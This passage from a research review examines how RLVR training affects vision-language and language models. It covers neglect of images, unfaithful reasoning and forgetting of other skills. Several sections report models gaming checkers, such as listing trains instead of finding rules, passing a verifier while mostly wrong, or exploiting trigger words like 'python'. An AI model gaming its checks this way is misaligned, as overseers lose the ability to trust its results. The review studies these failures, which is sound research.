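Blocking could then work in the model's favour. If the model already solves a problem by reading it properly, little error remains from which to learn a shortcut. Broad knowledge therefore offers some protection, but it offers less on the problems developers prefer to train on, which the model gets right only some of the time. If the model's sound reasoning has a strength of 0.6 out of a maximum of 1, the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that a new and equally noticeable shortcut would end up with half of the remaining 0.4. A more noticeable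 shortcut would get more.

Park and colleagues found that such protection can be short-lived. They trained whole networks on images whose textures matched the object no more often than chance, and the networks correctly identified 30.5% of objects with misleading textures. After one pass through images where the texture revealed the class, this fell to 4.7%. These networks were small and had learned little beforehand, and texture was an unusually reliable shortcut, so the protection might last longer in a large language model. Keeping the trained model close to its base model may protect it further.

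Knowing a better method doesn't guarantee using it. In the water-jar experiment, people overlooked the short method without having lost the ability to use it. A broadly trained language model resembles them, so a skill it doesn't show is more likely to be unused than lost.

### What later experiments should find

Each cause that also applies to neural networks leads to a prediction. Practice alone can cause narrowing, so to show that the reward is responsible, an experiment also has to train a model on the same problems without outcome-based reward.

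| If this is right | Experiments should find |
|---|---|
| A cue that already works leaves little error for others to correct | Models neglect the evidence when a shortcut reliably gives the right answer, and neglect it less when the shortcut sometimes fails in training |
| A shortcut can remove the entire signal from a final-answer reward | Rewarding only the final answer causes more neglect than training on worked solutions to the same problems |
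| Skills compete for shared parameters | Unrewarded abilities decline as training continues, and including them in the training prevents much of the decline |
| A score contains little information, and broad learning came first | Most missing skills return with a suitable prompt, more attempts or brief retraining, and few are lost |

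## Does a model rewarded for right answers learn to look at the evidence?

An experimenter can test directly whether a vision-language model neglects evidence by removing the picture it is asked about. In these models, a vision encoder network turns patches of an image into tokens, which a language model processes along with the question. RLVR works as it does for text, so a right answer earns the reward whether or not the model used the picture.

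Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran many such tests in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They used two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, with about 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. All their training runs used GRPO.

### Learning geometry from grey canvases

They first trained the 3B model for 100 steps on geometry problems that came with diagrams. Depending on the run, the model saw the real diagram, a written description of it, a plain grey canvas or nothing. They then tested every version on 601 new problems. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of these with the diagram and 6.8% without it. The table shows the average gains over three runs, in percentage points.

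| Shown with each question in training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +23.8 | +3.6 |
| Written description | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | +4.4 |
| Grey canvas | +12.5 | +3.2 |

The models trained on grey canvases gained about half as much as those trained on real diagrams. For the 7B model, the grey-canvas gain was 78% of the real-diagram gain (margin of error 64% to 92%), based on one run of each kind.

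The last column shows that even the blind-trained models needed the diagrams to do well on the test. They could already read diagrams to some extent, and training seems to have improved how they used the information. Some of the gain may come from stating answers clearly, since the untrained model gave no readable answer to 104 of the 601 problems. But on the other 497, blind training produced about half of the full gain.

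Blind training can work because many picture questions are partly answerable from their text. Google's Gemma 3, for example, answered 43% of the free-form questions in a popular training collection with the pictures and 31% without them. For multiple-choice tests, Ye and colleagues subtract the score c that guessing would earn:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}.$$

On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, the untrained 3B model scored 46.5% with the pictures and 39.4% without them. Guessing would score 26.0%, so the model kept about 65% (13.4/20.5) of its above-chance score without the pictures. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it kept only 27%. Without subtracting chance, the two tests would look alike, at 85% and 83%.

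### Better geometry, worse reading of pictures

To find out which visual skills had improved, the researchers made pairs of pictures that differed in one fact, so that the same question had a different answer for each. A model earned credit only if it got both right. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it scores zero.

After 100 training steps on real diagrams, the 3B model scored 14.3 points higher at reading a value that an arrow pointed to. Training on grey canvases improved its score by almost as much, 13.8 points. The model's score at finding a named point in a coordinate plot and reading its position hardly changed with real diagrams (+1.8 points) and fell slightly with grey canvases (−2.8).

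Longer training did more harm. In two further runs, the 3B model trained for 400 steps, always with real diagrams:

| Step | Geometry problems solved, run 1 / run 2 | Named points located, run 1 / run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% / 17.5% | 45.5% / 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% / 42.8% | 47.7% / 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% / 49.6% | 45.0% / 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% / 44.9% | 44.0% / 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% / 45.3% | 40.7% / 41.3% |

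The model's geometry score showed a large and lasting improvement, but the model became worse at locating a point than it had been at the start. A developer who watched only the geometry score would have missed this decline, which is modest but statistically significant in both runs. Its cause is unclear because these runs were not only longer than the earlier ones but also used a different selection of problems and a different reward, and allowed the vision encoder to change. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practising geometry, because it had no comparison model that learned from worked solutions to the same problems.

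The three 3B models trained on grey canvases each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same in all three. The models nearly always gave the same wrong answer, most often 1 when the right answer was −1. Models trained on real diagrams made many of the same mistakes, so the grey canvases were not the cause. Geometry problems mostly ask for lengths and angles, which are positive, so training on them may have taught the models to favour positive numbers. If so, some of the decline comes from a new answering habit, and the models may still be able to see where the point is. Sampling many answers to each question would help show whether they have lost this ability or just aren't using it.

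### The K8 scene

Ye and colleagues argue that a reward doesn't teach a model to look at a picture unless the model has to look to earn it. They therefore built tasks that a model can't solve without finding something in the picture. One picture shows eight labelled points on a coordinate grid, with this question: "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the altered version of the picture, K8 is at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer to the same question is now 6.

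The question doesn't name K8, so the model has to compare the points, pick out the lowest and read its position. An easier version names K8, and the easiest also marks it with an arrow. In other pairs, the change makes a different point the lowest, or alters the picture without affecting the answer. The model therefore has to tell which changes affect the answer.

The reward also has to leave room for learning. GRPO compared five attempts at each question, and if the model has a probability p of being right, the chance that the five include both right and wrong answers is

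$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5.$$

This is 94% when p is 50% and about 10% when p is 2%. Before training, the researchers had the 7B model attempt every question 16 times with the picture and 16 times without it. Without the picture, 133 of 46,080 answers were right. On 93% of the questions, the model was right in some attempts with the picture and wrong in others, and it was right more often than without the picture.

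The training set had 2,880 questions about scenes with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate, as in the K8 example, and half asked which point fitted the description. The reward was ordinary:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{right answer}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{right format}].$$

The 7B model was tested on new scenes with 20 points, more crowded than any in training. Its accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. A run with a different random seed reached 89.5%. The model also improved on easier versions of the task that it had never practised. Its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 95.0% when the question named the point, and from 61.0% to 89.0% when the question named the point and an arrow also marked it.

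The average training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on new crowded scenes kept rising until about step 75, so the reward was a poor indicator of when the model had finished learning.

The vision encoder did not change in these runs, so the language model received the same image tokens before and after training. The tokens already held the information needed for most of the right answers, and training made the language model better at using it.

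### What taught the model to look

Replacing the pictures with grey canvases at test time reduced the trained model's accuracy to zero, so the model did use the pictures. Replacing them during training removed the gain. After 30 steps, across four seeds, the models trained on real scenes had gained 32 points on average, while those trained on grey canvases had lost 3.

The second control has a weakness, because the grey canvases also removed nearly all the reward for right answers. At the start of training, only 2–5% of the groups of attempts at the coordinate question included both right and wrong answers, compared with 58–67% for real scenes. The blind models may have learned nothing because they almost never succeeded.

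A third control avoids this problem. The researchers kept the real pictures but added to each prompt a caption written by a larger model that was not given the questions. The captions often listed the coordinates needed for the answer. From the caption alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of the coordinate questions about new scenes with 8 points and 41–45% of those about new scenes with 12 points.

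By step 30, the models trained with captions answered 97–98% or more of the questions correctly and earned almost the full reward. But their accuracy at finding the target from the picture alone rose only 12 points, compared with 32 for models trained on the same pictures without captions. Adding captions to the test raised their accuracy only to 61–66%, still below the 73–76% that the other models reached without captions.

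This is strong evidence for the prediction that a working cue leads a model to neglect others, as in blocking. The pictures, questions, reward rule and amount of training were the same. The models with captions received enough rewards, but they had less need to learn from the picture.

Training on such tasks alone has a drawback, however. The researchers mixed the new tasks with ordinary picture questions in different proportions and trained the 7B model for 30 steps on each mixture. The untrained model scored 50.9% on a separate set of ordinary questions.

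| Share of new tasks in training | Gain in finding the target, in points | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | +27.0 | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9% |

When the new tasks made up one third of the mixture, the model achieved over 80% of the largest gain, and its ordinary score did not fall below where it started. Using only the new tasks lowered that score by 9 points, almost entirely because accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. The new tasks had no multiple-choice questions, so the model may have lost the habit of choosing from a list. Each mixture had only one run.

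Model size mattered in both parts of the study. In ordinary geometry training with real diagrams, the 7B model became slightly better at locating named points (+3.5 points), while the 3B model did not clearly improve. But blind training reproduced more of the 7B model's geometry gain than of the 3B model's, so a larger model does not necessarily learn more from the pictures. Both sizes improved on the new tasks, but the 3B model needed more training. On scenes like those in training, the 3B model after 30 steps roughly matched the 7B model after 10. On more crowded scenes it still trailed, at 54.5% to 67.5%.

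These results come from one model family and simple coordinate plots. The skill carried over to an older set of coordinate plots, where the 7B model's accuracy at locating named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Accuracy at reading marked values in a different style of plot rose by at most about 5 percentage points.

### Longer reasoning and less attention to the picture

Earlier work used attention weights to measure how much a model looks at an image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models trained to reason at length about pictures against the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. The reasoning models did worse on five tests of perception and hallucinated more often, describing things that were not there. In the examples the researchers analysed, the reasoning model also gave less attention to image tokens and more to the instructions. Attention to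 the image fell further when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it reason for longer.

Accuracy usually rose as reasoning got longer and then fell, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning lowered accuracy on both.

The comparison gives little evidence that rewarding final answers makes models neglect the evidence more than training on worked solutions does. On four of the perception tests, models trained only with reinforcement learning did better than models that had first learned to imitate worked reasoning through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On Liu, Xu and colleagues' own perception questions, the four 7B models trained only with reinforcement learning scored 60–63%, and the two that had SFT first scored 56% and 59%. But these were existing models with different training data, so the researchers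 describe their conclusions about training as observational.

### Attending to something without using it

How much attention a model gives a picture does not always match how much it uses the picture. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used pictures on which people had marked the region containing the answer. The deeper layers of several models gave that region much more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the final answer was wrong. The researchers then highlighted the regions that each model already attended to and asked again. Accuracy improved without any training, so some of the errors came from the models failing to use information they had picked up.

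A model can attend to the right details and still answer from memory. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that a Qwen model attended to the right details in pictures of flags, car logos and three-legged animals, but its answers relied heavily on what it had memorised about such things. *See What You Are Told* (2025) also found that some irrelevant image patches attract a lot of attention regardless of the text, because of properties of the patches themselves.

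Researchers had the same argument about text. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) showed that researchers could often move a model's attention to entirely different words and still get almost the same prediction. A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, questioned that test's assumptions. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the reply found that these artificial attention patterns did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained models and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to what matters for the output. Those models were older and simpler than today's, but the same caution applies.

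A better test is to change the model's attention and see whether its answers change. In *Do MLLMs Really See It*, Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 100 questions and reduced a model's attention to the part of the picture that held the answer. Accuracy was 14% with normal attention, 10% with a tenth of it and 3% with none. The model clearly needed some attention to that region, but a 90% cut lowered accuracy by only four points. With so few right answers to begin with, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

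### Rewarding attention directly

If a final-answer reward does not reliably teach a model to look at the evidence, developers can add a reward for looking. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why this might help in *Perception or Reasoning?*. They gave models picture descriptions written by a stronger model and counted how many errors this fixed. Reinforcement learning tended to help less on tests where the descriptions fixed more errors.

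Their explanation starts with how a transformer layer uses a picture. The information it takes from the image is a weighted sum over patches,

$$h = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where a<sub>j</sub> is the attention to patch j and v<sub>j</sub> is the information from that patch. If J is the training objective, its slope with respect to the attention is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_j} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}.$$

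The reward therefore favours more attention to a patch only if using more of its information would make the rewarded words more likely. If the text already reveals the answer, the gradient on attention to the patch is close to zero. When a model attends to the right place but then makes an arithmetic mistake, the low score wrongly penalises its attention as well as its arithmetic.

An earlier method, OPAD, has this second problem because it preserves the attention patterns of successful attempts and pushes the model away from those of failed ones. On average, it did about as well as ordinary GRPO. Yang and colleagues instead take the best of several attempts at the same question and pull the attention of the below-average attempts towards that of the best one. When they used a random attempt as the target, the smaller model averaged 45.5, below the 46.5 of ordinary GRPO, so copying attention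 helps only if the copied attempt is a good one.

Ou and colleagues reward attention to the object that the question is about, using training pictures with the object's location marked. If a is the average attention to the object's patches and v the average over the whole picture, the reward is approximately

$$r_v = \tanh\!\left(\log\frac{a}{v}\right).$$

The reward is 0 if the object gets no more attention than the average patch and 0.6 if it gets twice as much. It counts only the 30% of words the model was least certain about. A model could in principle earn this reward by attending to the object without using what it sees.

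*Faithful-MR1* (2026) addresses that risk by first checking which words in the model's response depend on the picture. It hides the relevant part of the picture and finds the words whose probabilities change. It then rewards the model for attending to the picture more at those words than elsewhere, but only if the final answer is right. Before this, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to attend to marked regions. In the paper's comparison of several training methods, accuracy was more closely related to how well a model used what it had seen than to how accurately it described the picture.

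*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) rewards perception without rewarding attention. The model answers simple questions about each picture, such as what length is marked on a line. Its score on these questions trains only the vision encoder, while its score on the final answer trains the rest of the model. The encoder is therefore no longer penalized for a reasoning mistake when it supplied the right information.

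The table gives average scores across seven tests, or nine for Ou and colleagues. The tests differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Model size | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2B | 44.0 | 46.5 | 49.4 |
| | 4B | 54.6 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| *Faithful-MR1* | 3B | 38.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| | 7B | 45.5 | 47.9 | 51.3 |
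| Cho and colleagues | 3B | 33.6 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| | 7B | 40.9 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Ou and colleagues | 4B | 59.2 | – | 62.2 |
| | 8B | 59.6 | – | 65.7 |

The first three methods beat ordinary GRPO by 2 to 4 points. Ou and colleagues measured their gains against the untrained model, so those gains include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. Part of the gain in *Faithful-MR1* may come from its extra round of SFT. Higher averages also don't prove that a model looks more carefully, since blind training raised scores too. On a perception test, Yang and colleagues' 2B model scored 22.7% before training, 21.3% after ordinary GRPO and 24.4% after training with their method. The difference is small and comes from a single training run.

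## Does the model learn the rule, or only a way to reach the answer?

The working that a language model writes before its answer doesn't reliably show whether it solved the problem properly. RLVR scores only the final answer, and the working can be wrong, vague or unrelated to how the model got there. But a model that writes working it didn't use may still understand the problem. A student can do a sum in her head, invent some working for the teacher and still understand the sum. Another student may write neat working but get full marks by spotting a pattern in the answer key, without understanding the sums.

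### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, devised two measures of written reasoning. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on it. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p<sub>k</sub> of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with p<sub>T</sub>, the probability after all T tokens, and average over every cut-off point:

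$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence that equals 0 when the two probabilities are the same. If the answer's probability stays at 90% throughout the reasoning, CIR is 0. If it stays at 10% for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.18 (with natural logarithms).

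Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning, leaving t′, and have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, follow it to an answer ŷ, once with the question q and once without:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(q,t') = \hat{y}(t')].$$

SR is a lenient measure. Reasoning can pass with missing steps, and so can clear but wrong reasoning, because the formula compares the second model's two answers only with each other.

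### Forty kinds of puzzle

Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, such as sorting words, counting bits and solving small sudokus. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model calculated slopes and found where lines crossed. On puzzles about rearranging a grid of numbers, it became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. For one type of puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

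The researchers then repeated the training but made the models answer without reasoning. On puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned scored about 5 points lower on average than those that didn't. Where at least one measure had ended high, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. So for many of the puzzles, the reasoning contributed nothing to the answer.

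Larger models may do better. SR generally rose during training for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, although CIR still ended near zero on some puzzles. The problem also appears in vision-language models. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often made their reasoning less faithful, even as it improved their accuracy.

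One of two remedies Yu and colleagues found was to use SFT before RLVR, teaching the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning without its final answers. They tried this on eight puzzles where RLVR alone had left both measures near zero (CIR at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1) and accuracy at about 30%. After SFT on just 64 examples, RLVR brought CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy reached roughly 50–63%. Rewarding right answers alone had therefore left the model with a worse method than it was capable of learning.

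The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \quad\text{or}\quad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}.$$

Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate SR by restating the question in its reasoning, but SR still rose when the researchers removed these restatements before measuring it.

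### What unused reasoning leaves open

A low CIR shows that the model had reached its answer before it wrote the reasoning, but not how it got there. The model may have applied the right rule internally, or it may have relied on a shortcut.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for signs of better understanding in the internal activity of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, at 13 checkpoints of RLVR. They planted mistakes in the model's correct solutions to school arithmetic problems. At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to use that activity to tell flawed solutions from sound ones. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Meanwhile, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

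The model's answers became more accurate, while its internal information about mistakes got neither better nor worse. This is weak evidence about understanding, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The gain in accuracy was also small, and the first checkpoint came 200 steps into training. A more direct test is to give the model problems where the rule and the shortcut give different answers.

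### Listing the trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built such a test from logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to write a rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on, without finding any pattern.

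To catch this, Helff and colleagues check the same answer again after renaming every train and car. A real rule still works because the colours and other properties haven't changed, while a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails the renamed one. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty.

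| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Some of the lists looked like rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, then named each car.

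Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because the eight models they classed as trained without it took none. But two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took none, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, which weakens the comparison. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renamed check. With the ordinary checker, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the renamed one levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check, there was almost no gap at any stage.

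The lists don't mean that the models failed to understand what a rule was. GPT-5 nano solved 74% of the puzzles at the second-easiest level with a real rule and listed trains in another 15%. With more effort, GPT-5 mini found more rules but also wrote more lists. These models seem to fall back on lists when they can't find the rule. During training, though, this fallback can keep a model from getting better at finding rules. Once a list earns the full reward, the reward no longer encourages the model to look for a rule, just as it didn't encourage Schwartz's participants to look for one once a repeated sequence of button presses kept earning rewards.

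### Consistent mistakes by the checker

The train puzzles also show that a rising reward can hide a falling number of correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this with two quantities: the share p of answers that the checker accepts, and the share q of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is

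$$p_G = p(1-q).$$

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 90%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 80%. The average reward has gone up by half, but correct answers have fallen from 30% to 18% of all answers.

Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The researchers first used SFT to make the model produce both correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect such errors from the training record alone, however detailed, because it would look the same if every accepted answer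 were correct. When they added outside information by properly checking a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

Some checker errors do less damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared different checker errors on sums with several decimal numbers, using Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
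|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | A longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

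A checker's errors are therefore not harmful just because they are consistent, since a model can learn to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejects. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Wrongly accepted answers are more dangerous because the model can learn to produce them, and once every attempt earns the reward, the reward no longer pushes the model to improve.

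The two trigger words had different effects because they brought different habits with them. A model that began with "Certainly!" went on to do the sum in the usual way. A model that wrote "python" produced computer code and then made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantage A* that a perfect checker would give to attempts y containing a pattern t:

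$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\,].$$

A positive value means that attempts with the pattern are right more often than other attempts at the same problem. Rewarding a common pattern tends to make accuracy collapse if its value is negative, but usually just stops progress if its value is positive.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict the harm well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though it caused fewer errors at the start. Where accuracy had stalled, using a perfect checker at every tenth step prevented most of the harm, but preventing the collapse took a perfect checker at every second step. The collapsed models may still be able to do arithmetic if asked to work without code.

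### Evidence that rewarding answers improves reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a reward for right answers also favours sound reasoning, even though the checker never looks at it. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with probability β, and the model reasons soundly with probability p<sub>c</sub>. In a large group of attempts, GRPO gives them these average advantages:

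$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p<sub>c</sub> = 0.3, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the advantages are about +0.87 and −0.37. Sound reasoning becomes more likely whenever α is greater than β.

To test this, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on mathematics. They used another model to judge the reasoning and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and sound reasoning. On two sets of hard competition problems, the trained model did better at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on easier tests and absent on a test with many physics problems. The judging model makes mistakes, though the researchers had it check each solution several times and inspected some of the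 hardest cases themselves.

In the researchers' own training run, the share of right answers backed by sound reasoning rose steadily from the start. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. GRPO can't correct these flaws once every attempt at a question reaches the right answer.

The theorem also concerns only the average. In the example above, a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.28, the same as a sound one. Flawed reasoning becomes rarer only because it fails more often, so a flawed method that reliably reaches the right answer will become more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a model has picked up misleading associations in pretraining.

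### When the answer requires the rule

These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different things. Wen and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning was sound, while Yu and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on it. The tasks also differed in how easily a model could reach the answer another way. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, express this as a ratio for each possible step in the reasoning:

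$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model takes the step})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{it does not})}.$$

In a simplified model of RLVR, ρ is the chance of earning the reward with a given reasoning step divided by the chance without it. Training makes the step more common if ρ is above 1 and less common if ρ is below 1. On a hard competition problem, a model rarely reaches the right answer without sound steps, so ρ is high for those steps. On a puzzle that the model can solve without writing anything, ρ is close to 1 and the reward hardly affects the reasoning. On a hard train puzzle, looking for a rule might succeed one time in ten, while giving a list always passes the ordinary checker. In that case, ρ is 0.1 for looking for a rule, so training discourages it.

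In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found both outcomes in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, when they rewarded only a final number. In one task, the model had to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time, and the reward depended on how many it found. The model also got better at choosing the right activities, and its most common answer named exactly the right set in 34% of the problems, up from 0.4%. In the other task, it had to find the longest series of increasing values in a list, and the reward depended on the length of the series. After a few updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning. It got better at stating the length but remained poor at identifying the series, which suggests that it was estimating the length from the general look of the list. When the researchers rewarded the exact series instead, the share it identified correctly rose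 from about 8% to 42%.

Even when a task requires the rule, a model that almost never succeeds may not learn it. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task in which a model must follow a chain of links from a starting point to its end. Under standard assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth can't always do this in a single step. For a very simple transformer, they prove that rewarding only the right endpoint teaches it to follow the chain link by link, and that this method also works on longer chains than those in training. But the training has to include enough problems that start near the end of the chain. Without these, the model learns almost nothing in any feasible amount of time.

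## Does training on one kind of task damage other abilities?

A model that learns a new task well may still get worse at others, because training changes parameters that its other skills also depend on. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an extreme case, known as catastrophic forgetting, in which small networks lost most of what they had learned on one task while training on the next.

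A single training step shows how it happens. Let L<sub>new</sub> be the loss on the task in training and L<sub>old</sub> the loss on an earlier one. A step of size η moves the parameters by −η∇L<sub>new</sub>, which changes the old loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the gradients of the old and new tasks' losses point in similar directions, training on the new task also lowers the old loss, and both skills improve. If they conflict, the old skill gets worse, and the new task's loss doesn't measure the damage. Mixing old examples into the training adds ∇L<sub>old</sub> to the step, which counteracts this.

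Neither RLVR nor SFT has a built-in way to protect a model's other abilities. In RLVR, the checker scores only the task being trained. An experiment has to teach the same task with both methods to show whether outcome-based reward does more damage than SFT.

### Learning one task by reward and by imitation

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained one set of models with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and another with SFT on the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the SFT example answers, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right result.

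They then tested every model on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (resistance to popular misconceptions), MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (instruction following), and HumanEval (writing short programs).

A model may forget less only because it learned less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, scores on the six benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain in the new skill came with a sharp drop. The same contrast appeared when a 7-billion-parameter robot model learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers. Larger models did not solve the problem for SFT, since models with 3, 7 and 14 billion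 parameters all lost old skills in reaching high accuracy on the chemistry questions.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with other models and tasks. Their SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows changes in percentage points for their two larger models. "Other tasks" is an average that includes mathematics and two safety tests.

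| Model and new task | SFT: new task | SFT: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
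| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

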